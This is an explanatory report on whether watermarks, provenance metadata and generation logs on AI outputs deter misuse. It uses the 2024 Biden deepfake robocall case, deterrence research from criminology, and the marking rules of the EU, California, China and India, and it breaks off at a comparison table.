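# Does making AI outputs traceable deter misuse?

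## What attribution and deterrence mean

Attribution means linking text, sound, images or video to their source, which may be AI in general, one company's service, one customer's account or one person. Governments have begun to require some of this through provenance mandates, laws under which AI outputs must carry information about their origin. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. The main aim of such rules is to let people tell synthetic content from other content. A further hope is that traceability will deter misuse, meaning that people will misuse AI less because they fear the consequences.

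### Four levels of attribution

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a phone call in which what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The FCC, the US communications regulator, said in its penalty decision (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024) that a calling firm placed 9,581 of these calls in one evening. Attribution of the recording could stop at any of four levels.

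| Level | What it means for the voice message | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Made by AI | Software produced the voice | Voters, who can disregard it; newsrooms, which can warn people; phone companies and platforms, which can block it |
| Made by this service | One company's software produced it | That company, which can search its records; regulators, who can put questions to it |
| Made from this account | One customer's login produced it | The company, which can close the account; investigators, who can demand the customer's details |
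| Made by this person | A particular human being made or ordered it | Prosecutors, regulators, courts, and victims who sue |

Each level of attribution took different evidence. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, reported that several deepfake detectors recognised Biden's voice as fake but could not identify the software that had made it. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the audio, cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared it with samples from more than 100 speech-generating systems. It concluded that the software of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup, had almost certainly made the audio. ElevenLabs' own checking tool gave only a 2 per cent likelihood that the voice on the phone recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs, but it gave an 84 per cent match for the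 copy that Pindrop had cleaned up.

The next step was to identify the account. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had suspended the user responsible. The company required a credit card for voice cloning, so it presumably also had information that could help identify the person behind the account.

That lead would have stopped at the New Orleans magician who made the audio, one step short of Steve Kramer, the political consultant who paid him $150 to do it. Kramer wrote the script and supplied the list of voters. He also had the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who knew nothing about them. This is a clear case of false attribution, which means linking an output to someone who did not make it. According to the FCC, investigators found Kramer through the telephone network. The carrier that first handled many of the calls named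 its customer, that customer named a sister firm, and the sister firm's client was Kramer. A perfect mark in the audio would have led to the magician, who could then have named Kramer.

### Watermarks, metadata and logs

A watermark is a pattern built into the content itself, which a detector can find but a reader or listener normally cannot. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "the weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would work, and the model ordinarily picks between them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced. In a simplified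 case where every choice is between two equally likely words, unmarked text would agree with the key about half the time, and 20 agreements out of 20 would occur by chance in roughly one in a million passages. The signal is weaker in short passages, computer code and strings of facts because they contain fewer free choices. A complete rewrite removes the watermark.

Since each provider has its own key, a positive result points to the service as well as to AI. It does not identify the user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user. Other designs could, in principle, identify the account. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), includes a user-specific message in its formal definition of an AI watermark, and lists detecting AI content, naming the model and identifying the user as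 separate aims. However, telling millions of users apart takes a longer message and risks naming the wrong one.

Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records content credentials. When a program creates or edits a picture, it records what it did, which tools it used, and whether AI was involved. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which program signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture or the record since. Deleting the record is easier than forging it, because a user can strip it out and keep the picture. C2PA therefore offers the option of pairing the record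 with a watermark or a fingerprint (a compact summary of the content), which a checker can use to find a stored copy of the record. This metadata normally traces a file only as far as the service that made it. The core standard doesn't identify people, partly for privacy, and although extensions let creators add their names, a fraudster has no reason to use them. In New Hampshire, voters heard a phone call and never received a file, so no credential would have reached them.

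A generation log is a provider's own record of what its system generated, when, and from which account, with nothing attached to the content itself. If someone sends the provider a suspicious clip, the provider can search its log for the same output or a similar fingerprint, and a matching entry gives the account. If the provider also holds payment details or has checked identities, it can link the account to a person. In *SoK*, another survey of watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) see three drawbacks to logging everything: it requires a lot of storage and coordination between companies, it could expose private exchanges, and it cannot cover open-source models. The last drawback applies to any open-weight model, meaning one whose files people can download and run on their own computers, because the provider sees neither the output nor an account.

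A log can also contain too little information to trace anyone. Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional under the European code, limit it to outputs, and say its purpose is to check whether a provider's system made a given item. They include no general commitment to log prompts or user interactions. A provider could therefore use such a log to confirm that its service made the Biden recording without the log showing who requested it.

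### Deterrence and its parts

In *Deterrence*, a review of criminology research, Nagin distinguishes deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping offenders in prison. He also distinguishes the threat of punishment from the experience of it, since people who have been to prison may offend as much afterwards as before, or slightly more. Here, deterrence means the effect of the threat.

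Blocking differs from deterrence because it works even on people who don't fear being caught. For example, ElevenLabs could refuse to clone a president's voice, and a phone company could drop calls that display a false number. A watermark can serve both purposes, because it can discourage people from making fakes and also let a platform detect and remove a fake, whoever made it. If fakes became rarer after watermarks were made mandatory, some of the decline might come from removal, so crediting all of it to deterrence would overstate the deterrent effect.

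The threat has three parts. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a penalty, severity is how heavy the penalty is, and swiftness is how soon it follows. Nagin treats certainty as a series of probabilities, including the chance of apprehension and the chance of conviction given apprehension. Investigators identified Kramer within weeks and he admitted organising the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The regulator fined him $6 million, and a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear. He has refused to pay either sum, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A would-be imitator might conclude that he would be identified but face little punishment.

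Still, the first link matters a good deal. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, work and standing whatever the court later decides, and Nagin reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of apprehension, the probability that the authorities identify and catch an offender, deters more than the severity of punishment. Marks act on that link, so the hope that they deter misuse deserves serious consideration. They don't affect severity. Kramer faced decades in prison under laws that had nothing to do with watermarks. Marks might make punishment swifter by shortening investigations, but they cannot speed up the courts. In Kramer's case, the calls went out in January 2024, the fine came that September and the civil order in November 2025. It is also unclear how much swifter punishment would add to deterrence. Nagin points out that, in theory, an offender always gains by putting off a fine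 but may sensibly want to get other punishments over with.

Perceived certainty is how likely a would-be offender thinks they are to be caught. Only this belief can deter, and it may be far from the truth. A watermark that identified every user would deter nobody if it were kept secret, even though it would raise the real chance of being caught. A false rumour of such a watermark might deter people for a while.

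Researchers express the size of the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in offending for a one per cent change in the probability of capture:

elasticity = (% change in offending) ÷ (% change in the probability of capture)

If the probability of being caught rises from 10 per cent to 11 per cent, an increase of one tenth, and offending falls by 3 per cent, the elasticity is −3 ÷ 10, or −0.3. The formula uses the relative change in probability, so the starting point makes a large difference. A rise of one percentage point doubles a probability of 1 per cent but increases a probability of 50 per cent by only a fiftieth. Where offenders now run almost no risk, a small absolute gain in tracing is therefore a large relative change.

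Displacement happens when an offender switches to another tool, place or method instead of stopping. Kramer could have hired a human impressionist, or found someone to run an open-weight voice model at home. If he had, ElevenLabs would have counted one fewer abuse of its service, but voters would have received the same call.

### The argument for deterrence, step by step

With these terms in place, the hope becomes an argument with four steps.

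1. Marks raise the probability that investigators will identify a person who misuses an AI system.
2. People who are thinking of misusing one notice that the probability has risen.
3. They weigh the added risk against what they stand to gain, and some of them decide that the misuse is no longer worth it.
4. Those people stop, instead of switching to a tool that leaves no trace.

Since Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, economists have used formulas to describe deterrence as a weighing of risk against gain. Zhao and colleagues list deterring academic dishonesty among the uses of a watermark. Students who expect a detector to flag an AI-written essay have a reason to write their own. This is an easy case because the teacher already knows who handed in the essay, so the lowest level of attribution, showing that AI wrote the text, is enough to expose the student. Showing that AI was used in an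 anonymous phone call would not identify the caller.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. If a mark identifies only the service, it does little to raise the chance of finding the person who used it. Even a mark that identifies the account doesn't deter someone who has never heard of it. Someone who knows about the mark may not mind being traced. Kramer testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI and described them as his "one good deed this year", and a man who expects to defend his act in public has less to fear from a trace. A caller who does mind can look for a tool that doesn't mark its output.

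The losses at each step also multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that marks make 70 per cent of would-be offenders easier to identify, 70 per cent of those notice, 70 per cent of those decide against the misuse, and 70 per cent of those do not go elsewhere. About 24 per cent of the original group would stop. If only 10 per cent noticed and the other figures stayed the same, about 3 per cent would stop. Strong evidence for one step therefore cannot make up for weak evidence on another, so the following sections examine each step in turn.

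## What deterrence research says about certainty and severity

In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which helped to found the theory of deterrence, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that certainty mattered more than harshness: "The certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression" (quoted in Nagin). If he was right, a technology that helps to identify offenders could deter more than a law that lengthens their sentences. Modern research largely supports him, but the best of it concerns police officers whom offenders can see, and watermarks are normally invisible.

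### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker turned the idea into a formula in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. In its simplest form, the rule is:

offend if gain > probability of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose someone could make $800 from a fraud using a cloned voice, with a 5 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $10,000. The expected cost is 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, so the fraud pays. If the probability doubles to 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to $1,000 and the fraud no longer pays. Doubling the penalty to $20,000 instead has the same effect.

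Catching people is expensive because it takes police, courts and equipment. Becker therefore reasoned that if offenders respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, society does best to catch very few of them and punish those few heavily. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) shows that the same conclusion holds if offenders dislike risk. By this logic, a government worried about deepfakes should raise the maximum sentence rather than try to trace them.

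Becker knew that people with experience of the courts disagreed. They generally thought that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. He explained this by offenders' attitude to risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $20,000 cost the same on average, but someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare, large loss more, while someone who enjoys risk will fear it less. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

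pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of punishment, Y the income from the offence, f the penalty in money and U the satisfaction that a given income brings. A small percentage rise in p lowers this sum in proportion to p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. The same percentage rise in f lowers it in proportion to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar to someone who has just paid the penalty. Probability has the larger effect if each extra dollar is worth more than the last, which is how economists define a taste for risk. Becker concluded that offenders, on balance, have such a taste.

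### Why probability weighs more

A more ordinary explanation is that arrest itself has a personal cost. Suppose arrest costs the fraudster $6,000 in lost work and standing, and courts impose an additional $8,000 penalty on half of the people arrested. The average cost of arrest is still $10,000, so doubling the chance of arrest from 5 to 10 per cent still doubles the expected cost to $1,000. But doubling the court's penalty raises the expected cost only to 0.05 × ($6,000 + $8,000), or $700, and the $800 fraud remains worthwhile.

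Another explanation is that people care less about the distant future. Becker counts the cost of prison as a discounted sum, in which later years weigh less than earlier ones. If each year counts for 80 per cent as much as the year before, adding a second year to a one-year sentence raises its cost by 80 per cent. Adding ten years to a ten-year sentence raises its cost by only about 11 per cent.

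Long sentences therefore bring diminishing returns. Nagin also reads the evidence as showing that lengthening a sentence can deter if it is short but does little if it is already long. Many offenders may not notice the change. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

### Tests of heavier punishment

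The early evidence for certainty was poor. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states and found less crime where a larger share of crimes led to prison, but no consistent link between crime and sentence length. Durlauf and Nagin point out that errors in counting crimes could produce this result, because the studies measured certainty as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes. Suppose two states have the same amount of crime and each sends 100 people to prison, but police in one record 1,000 crimes while police in the other, who keep better records, count 1,250. The second state appears to have 25 per cent more crime and a lower certainty of punishment (8 per cent instead of 10), although only the record-keeping differs. Comparing AI services by the share of reported misuse they trace would have the same flaw.

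Nagin puts more weight on five later studies. *The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008) reports an experiment in New Jersey with 198 people on probation who had fallen behind on fines and other court-ordered payments and were randomly assigned to three groups. Under ordinary supervision, 13 per cent eventually paid everything they owed, compared with 39 per cent of those who received a formal notice threatening jail. A third group received the notice along with community service and help in finding work, and 34 per cent paid in full, so the additions made no clear difference. The threat of jail was strong because it was immediate and believable, although the time in jail would have been short.

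The other four studies examined much heavier penalties. Under California's "three strikes" law, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one and had been tried for an offence that would have counted as a second, but were convicted of something less. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison. Arrests were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. The effect was real, but it took an enormous increase in punishment. It implies an elasticity of about −0.1, meaning that sentences 10 per cent longer reduce crime by about 1 per cent. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have.

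Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, prosecuted people with felony records for gun crimes in federal court, where sentences were much longer than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult and juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends. They found no sign that the longer sentences deterred anyone.

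Two studies looked at the birthday on which young offenders pass from juvenile to adult courts, where they usually face more certain and more severe punishment. If that prospect deters them, offending should drop abruptly at that age. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny drop at 18 in the criminal histories of young people in Florida, and it could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey in which young men reported their crimes and estimated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car. Their estimates were 5.2 percentage points higher on average once they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported.

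### Tests of policing

The evidence on police is stronger. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud and similar offences changed less. Police research may therefore be a poor guide to AI misuse, since many harmful uses of synthetic media are frauds.

Researchers now also look for changes in policing that have nothing to do with the crime rate. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C. During four periods of high alert in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime there fell.

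The best-known experiment concerns "hot spots", the few places where much of a city's crime happens. In Minneapolis, researchers had found that 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd then chose some hot spots at random and had police roughly double their patrols there. Total calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with the other hot spots. Doubling patrols need not double the chance of arrest, so dividing the fall in calls by the increase in patrols, which gives about −0.1, does not measure the elasticity of crime with respect to that chance. Later results are generally similar. In a review by Anthony Braga and colleagues, 20 of 25 tests of hot-spots policing found significant reductions in crime.

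Nagin's conclusion from this evidence is narrower than Beccaria's. Suppose police arrest 10 per cent of offenders, prosecutors charge half of those arrested, and courts convict and punish 80 per cent of those charged. The overall chance of punishment is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4 per cent. Doubling the arrest rate would raise it to 8 per cent, and so would charging everyone arrested. The two reforms are equally good in Becker's formula, but the evidence that certainty deters comes almost entirely from the arrest stage, so Nagin limits the claim to the chance of being caught. He adds that research on policing and on perceptions of risk does not address whether mandatory imprisonment after arrest deters. NIJ likewise finds no evidence that deterrence increases with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment.

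This is encouraging for tracing, which acts on the apprehension stage, but later stages can matter too. In the New Jersey study by Weisburd and colleagues, the courts already knew who owed them money. The study made jail more likely for those who didn't pay, without changing detection, and payment rose sharply. A lack of evidence about the later stages is therefore no reason to ignore them.

### Sentinels and investigators

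Police can affect the risk of apprehension in two ways. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, call officers "sentinels" when their presence discourages someone from starting a crime, and "apprehension agents" when they pursue an offender afterwards. A thief who sees an officer beside a shop expects to leave with nothing and perhaps to go to jail. An arrest the week after a theft can deter only future crimes, by the thief or by others who hear of the arrest.

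Nearly all the strong evidence concerns sentinels. On investigation, Nagin and colleagues cite research going back to the 1970s that found little benefit from faster responses or better detective work. Most people call the police well after the event, when the offender has gone. When police solve a crime, it is usually because they caught someone at the scene or found a witness who could identify the offender. Despite modern forensic methods, the share of crimes that police solved stayed roughly stable for several types of crime between 1970 and 2007, and for homicide it fell from 92 per cent in 1961 to 61 per cent in 2005.

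Most improvements in investigation did not catch many more people, so these findings don't show what a large increase in detection would do. The evidence that investigation deters is thin partly because researchers have had few such increases to study.

Nagin and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how much extra risk is enough. They assume that each criminal opportunity carries its own probability of apprehension, and that an offender accepts any opportunity below a personal limit. Leaving out some smaller terms, the limit is:

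highest acceptable risk = gain ÷ (chance of punishment once caught × cost of punishment)

For a fraudster who stands to gain $800 and would lose $10,000 on average if arrested, fraud stops being worthwhile when the risk of arrest exceeds 8 per cent. Raising the risk from 5 to 7 per cent would catch more fraudsters but would not deter this one, while raising it to 10 per cent would. If everyone had the same limit, raising the risk above it would deter everyone at once. In reality limits differ, so each increase in risk deters some people but not others.

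The model also shows why the share of crimes solved is a poor measure of deterrence. In one example, offenders accept any risk up to 40 per cent and so exploit 6.4 per cent of all opportunities, and police solve 30 per cent of the resulting crimes. Police then concentrate on the opportunities with risks between 30 and 40 per cent and make them too risky to attempt. Crime falls by more than half, but the share solved falls to 22.5 per cent because only the crimes that are hardest to solve remain. Likewise, an AI company that traced a growing share of reported misuse might be catching people without deterring them, and the share could fall even if deterrence were working.

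### How far the comparison with a watermark holds

A hidden watermark mostly helps investigate misuse after it has happened. It has no effect on an offender until somebody finds a suspicious item, runs a detector on it and asks the provider where it came from. By then the item has usually reached its audience. Thousands of New Hampshire voters had heard the fake Biden message before anyone analysed the recording, and identifying Steve Kramer could not undo that. A fraudster who receives a bank transfer the same afternoon also has the money before tracing begins. The strongest findings in police research therefore cannot simply be applied to hidden watermarks.

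In some respects, though, the comparison understates the potential of watermarks. A detective often starts without a suspect and depends on witnesses, whereas a mark that identifies an account provides a lead wherever it survives. Police can also patrol only a few streets at a time, but a provider can mark everything its service produces. Watermarks could therefore raise the chance of identification by much more than faster police cars did. The main evidence that tracing people after the act can deter misconduct comes from DNA databases, which link traces from a crime scene to a known person.

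Taxation gives some support as well. *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 1998) describes Robert Kagan's work on how much of each kind of income Americans declare. They declare most of their wages, dividends and interest, which employers and banks also report to the tax authority. They declare much less income from small businesses, which officials would have to trace through bank and business records, and hardly any cash from the informal economy. No officer watches people fill in their tax returns, so records alone seem to have a strong effect. However, the tax authority already has the taxpayer's name, and people who earn cash may differ from employees in other ways. A generation log would resemble wage reporting only if it covered most misuse and led reliably to a real person.

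A provider such as a voice-cloning service could also warn users, before producing a recording, that it marks every output and can link it to their account. Like a police officer on the corner, the warning would be present when someone decides whether to go ahead, but it could not intervene. Users would also have reason to ignore it if nobody was ever caught. Nagin and colleagues make the same point about police, who lose credibility as sentinels if they are ineffective at making arrests.

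A platform that detects marked files and refuses to publish them is closer to a real sentinel, because it removes the gain from misuse. Some people might then not try, though the rest of the benefit would come from blocking the files. The platform needs only a mark showing that AI made the file, so this approach does not support a case for tracing individual users.

### Disputes about the size of the effect

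Some of the evidence that certainty deters comes from surveys that ask people how likely they think they are to be caught and whether they have broken the law. People who think the risk is high generally report fewer offences. Raymond Paternoster reviewed such surveys from 1972 to 1986 in *The deterrent effect of the perceived certainty and severity of punishment* and argued that offending probably causes the low estimates of risk, rather than the reverse, because people who offend and get away with it learn that the risk is low.

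Panel studies can separate the two explanations by recording people's beliefs first and their offences over the following period. When researchers did this and accounted for other influences, the moderate effect of perceived certainty disappeared, as did the effect of severity. This seriously challenges step 3 of the argument for deterrence, in which people who see a higher risk decide against the offence.

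Critics replied that a belief recorded in January may have changed by the time an opportunity arises in October. Other researchers therefore described a situation, such as a chance to drive home drunk or to cheat on a tax return, and asked people both how risky it was and whether they would do it. People who saw more risk were consistently less willing, although what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Nagin and Paternoster also reanalysed the data from Paternoster's own panel and this time found clear signs of deterrence, even when beliefs came before behaviour. By 1998, Nagin thought researchers in the field had reached a consensus that the effect was real.

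The deterrent effect of certainty may still be small. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that perceived certainty matters more than speed or severity, but describes deterrence as a costly way to make minor gains. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. He also reports an estimate by Paternoster that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour.

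If that 30 per cent threshold applied to AI misuse, raising the perceived chance of being traced from 1 to 5 per cent would achieve almost nothing. A constant elasticity would instead predict a substantial fall in misuse, because the increase is fivefold. A single threshold for all offences is hard to believe, since the acceptable risk should depend on what a person stands to gain and lose. But the possibility of a threshold is a good reason not to apply elasticities from ordinary crime to offences that start with almost no risk of being caught.

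Even a very high chance of detection does not always change behaviour much. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation frequent random drug tests and a short stay in jail immediately after each violation. In a randomised trial by Hawken and Kleiman, police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes within a year, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. Lattimore and colleagues then tested similar programmes with about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Over 650 days, police arrested 40 per cent of those in the programmes and 44 per cent of those who were not. Researchers still disagree about why the effect was so much weaker. Many of these people had addictions, so a calculating fraudster may respond more strongly than they did. Still, the results show that success in one place does not reliably predict success in another.

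Finally, the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. Nagin points out that Weisburd and colleagues called their result the miracle of the cells, not the miracle of certainty. The penalty need not be harsh, but it has to outweigh the gain. Suppose an AI company traces every fraudulent recording to an account but only closes the account. If opening another costs $20, a fraudster with $800 to gain is certain to lose $20 and will carry on.

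## What current laws and systems make traceable

A company can close a fraudster's account only if it knows which account made the fraudulent recording. Neither the European Union nor California requires AI providers to know this. China requires them to check who their users are and to keep logs, and India requires them to warn users that they can lose their anonymity if they misuse the service. In all four places, the mark itself mainly shows that AI made an item and, usually, which provider's AI made it.

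### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires synthetic text, images, audio and video to be marked. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and usable across different systems, as far as is technically feasible (European Commission, *Article 50*). It does not have to name the company or the customer, so the law itself requires only the lowest level of attribution, which is that the content was made by AI.

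The rule also applies to foreign companies if people use the output in the EU. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The EU AI Act requires providers to put a hidden mark in AI outputs, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this does not apply to source code, so malicious software from an AI system may carry no mark. The Act separately requires visible labels on deepfakes, but only from organisations and people who use AI professionally. Someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate for private reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it under the Act, although the provider's hidden mark should still be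 in the picture.

The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show they comply with the law, and those that don't must prove their own methods are adequate.

Signatories must normally attach a signed, time-stamped record to images, audio, video and documents that can hold metadata, and also embed a watermark in them. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs no mark. Most scam text messages and many fake reviews are probably shorter than that.

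The signed record only has to show whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code encourages but doesn't require providers to add the names of the company and the system. The record will usually identify the service anyway, because C2PA's content credentials show who signed them, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers them the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for metadata.

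Detectors also trace an item to the service that made it. Each signatory must offer a detector for its own marks, generally free of charge. The police, journalists and researchers, among others, must get free and unlimited use. Providers may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because those results are less reliable. Anyone who checks an item can download a signed result with a hash of the item and the time of the check, which could later help prove what the detector found. The provider must delete the item straight after the check and may not use it for anything else, apart from narrow exceptions such as security. Uploading a fake to a detector therefore doesn't start a search for the account that made it, and somebody has to request that search separately.

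A person with a suspicious picture may also not know whose detector to try. IPTC says fact-checkers have to upload images to one provider's system after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by running a shared detector or publicly labeling content with the detector to use. Such a system could have shortened Pindrop's search for the software behind the fake Biden message in New Hampshire.

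The Code leaves any tracing beyond the service to each company. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the first draft, from December 2025, required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", but the final version made both optional. Providers that keep such logs must let users control what the logs contain and how long they are kept. On a plain reading, someone planning a fraud could choose to have less recorded. These limits apply to logs that help to recognise content. Companies can still keep account, payment and security records for other reasons, subject to data protection law, but the Code does not require them to link those records to individual outputs.

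### What providers have deployed

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Midjourney, a popular image generator, or ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company in the New Hampshire case. Article 50 still applies to both if they serve the European market, but they would have to show in some other way that they comply.

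According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 14 of the 18 models it listed in November 2026 had all three kinds of marking: text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks when customers use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, and content credentials on files. The other four, all older models, had only one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably watermark text if a customer changes the settings that control how random its word choices are. Anthropic marks output worldwide because it doesn't yet have a dependable way to limit marking to Europe, so the European law has brought watermarks to users in countries that don't require them.

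According to Anthropic, neither the text watermark nor the credential on a file contains anything that identifies the user. Both show only that Claude was involved, and Claude may have just translated or heavily edited someone else's work. An investigator who learns that Claude produced a text can still ask Anthropic whether it kept records that show who requested it.

Other companies' marks may contain more information than Claude's. Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, but companies that use related methods need not embed the same information. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all accepted the Code as a minimum, and a mark with no information about the user satisfies it.

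Evidence on how well tools mark their output comes largely from the companies themselves. The Code lets signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms then label the content. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label synthetic content. The platforms labelled the posts inconsistently, and even LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best, left some unlabelled. A missing label could mean that the tool added no mark, that the mark was lost during uploading, or that the platform ignored it. To find out which, an auditor would have to run the original files through the provider's detector before posting them.

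### California's unique identifier

California's AI Transparency Act requires more information in the mark than the European rule does. Its marking duties also began on 2 August 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* limits these duties to images, audio and video, excluding text, and to systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. A small voice-cloning site could therefore be exempt.

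The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires the hidden mark to give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a web link. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Both requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. Californian law therefore requires the mark to identify the service, while the AI Act requires only a sign that AI was used.

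The identifier could take tracing further. It does not name the user, but an AI provider that records which account received each identifier can find the account at once, without comparing a suspicious clip with everything it has ever generated. The section on marking does not require providers to keep these records.

TechInformed reports that Californian law also generally bars providers of detection tools from keeping users' personal information or personal provenance data, meaning details of origin that could identify someone. This protects people who upload content for checking, but it does not stop a provider from recording who generated the content.

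The law also covers businesses that license a provider's system. The provider must require them by contract to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This gives providers a reason to act against business customers who disable marking, but only if they find out.

### China's verified accounts

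Since 10 January 2023, AI services in China have had to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish content. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also require services to review what users enter and what the system produces, store logs, report illegal content and take action against the users responsible. Providers must supply data and technical help when the authorities inspect them. The European Code and California's marking rules contain no comparable requirements.

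China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require providers to put their name or code and a reference number in each file's metadata. Content that could mislead people also needs a visible or audible label. Providers may supply a version without that label if a user asks for one, but they must state the user's responsibilities in the service agreement and keep the relevant logs for at least six months, so that there is a record of content that could more easily pass as real.

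Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a translation of the accompanying technical standard, describes a metadata field called "AIGC" that holds the provider's name or code and a unique number for the item. The field also has space for the name of the platform that distributes the item and a second number that the platform assigns. A file could therefore give investigators two leads, one to the account that generated it and another to the account that posted it.

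The weak point is the connection between the file and these records. The standard allows watermarks but doesn't require them, and a screenshot doesn't preserve the file's metadata. The standard also makes protection against tampering optional, so someone could edit an unprotected label to name a different provider. The Measures forbid people to delete or falsify labels maliciously, but this may not deter someone already planning a fraud.

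### India's warning to users

India's rules on synthetic content, in force since 20 February 2026, cover realistic images, audio and video but, as Freshfields notes, not AI-generated text. Lawful synthetic content needs a clear label and permanent metadata, where technically feasible. Summaries differ on what the metadata must contain. SCC Online (2026) describes a choice between a unique identifier and information about the tool, while Chambers lists the identifier as a requirement. Either way, the metadata points first to the service, and can be traced to an account only if the service has recorded who made the item.

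Unusually, the amendments require services that generate synthetic content to tell users the consequences of unlawful use. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, an analysis of the amendments, attributes this duty to rule 3(1)(ca). Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026), an Indian law firm, lists the consequences as suspension or closure of the account, a report to the police if the conduct is an offence that must be reported, and disclosure of the user's identity to a victim who complains, in accordance with applicable law. Platforms must also remind users at least every three months, instead of once a year, of their terms and the penalties for breaking them.

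Of the four sets of rules, India's acts most directly on perceived certainty, because a warning gives users a reason to think about being identified. The warning can work only if users read and believe it, and a notice every three months is less immediate than an on-screen message just before someone clones a voice. A service can also disclose only what it knows, so if a user signed up with a throwaway email address, the victim may learn only that address.

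### From a mark to a named person

The table compares what the four sets of rules require. The last column gives the level of attribution investigators could expect if a mark survived and everyone complied.

| Place | Content covered | What the mark must contain | Records or warnings required | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
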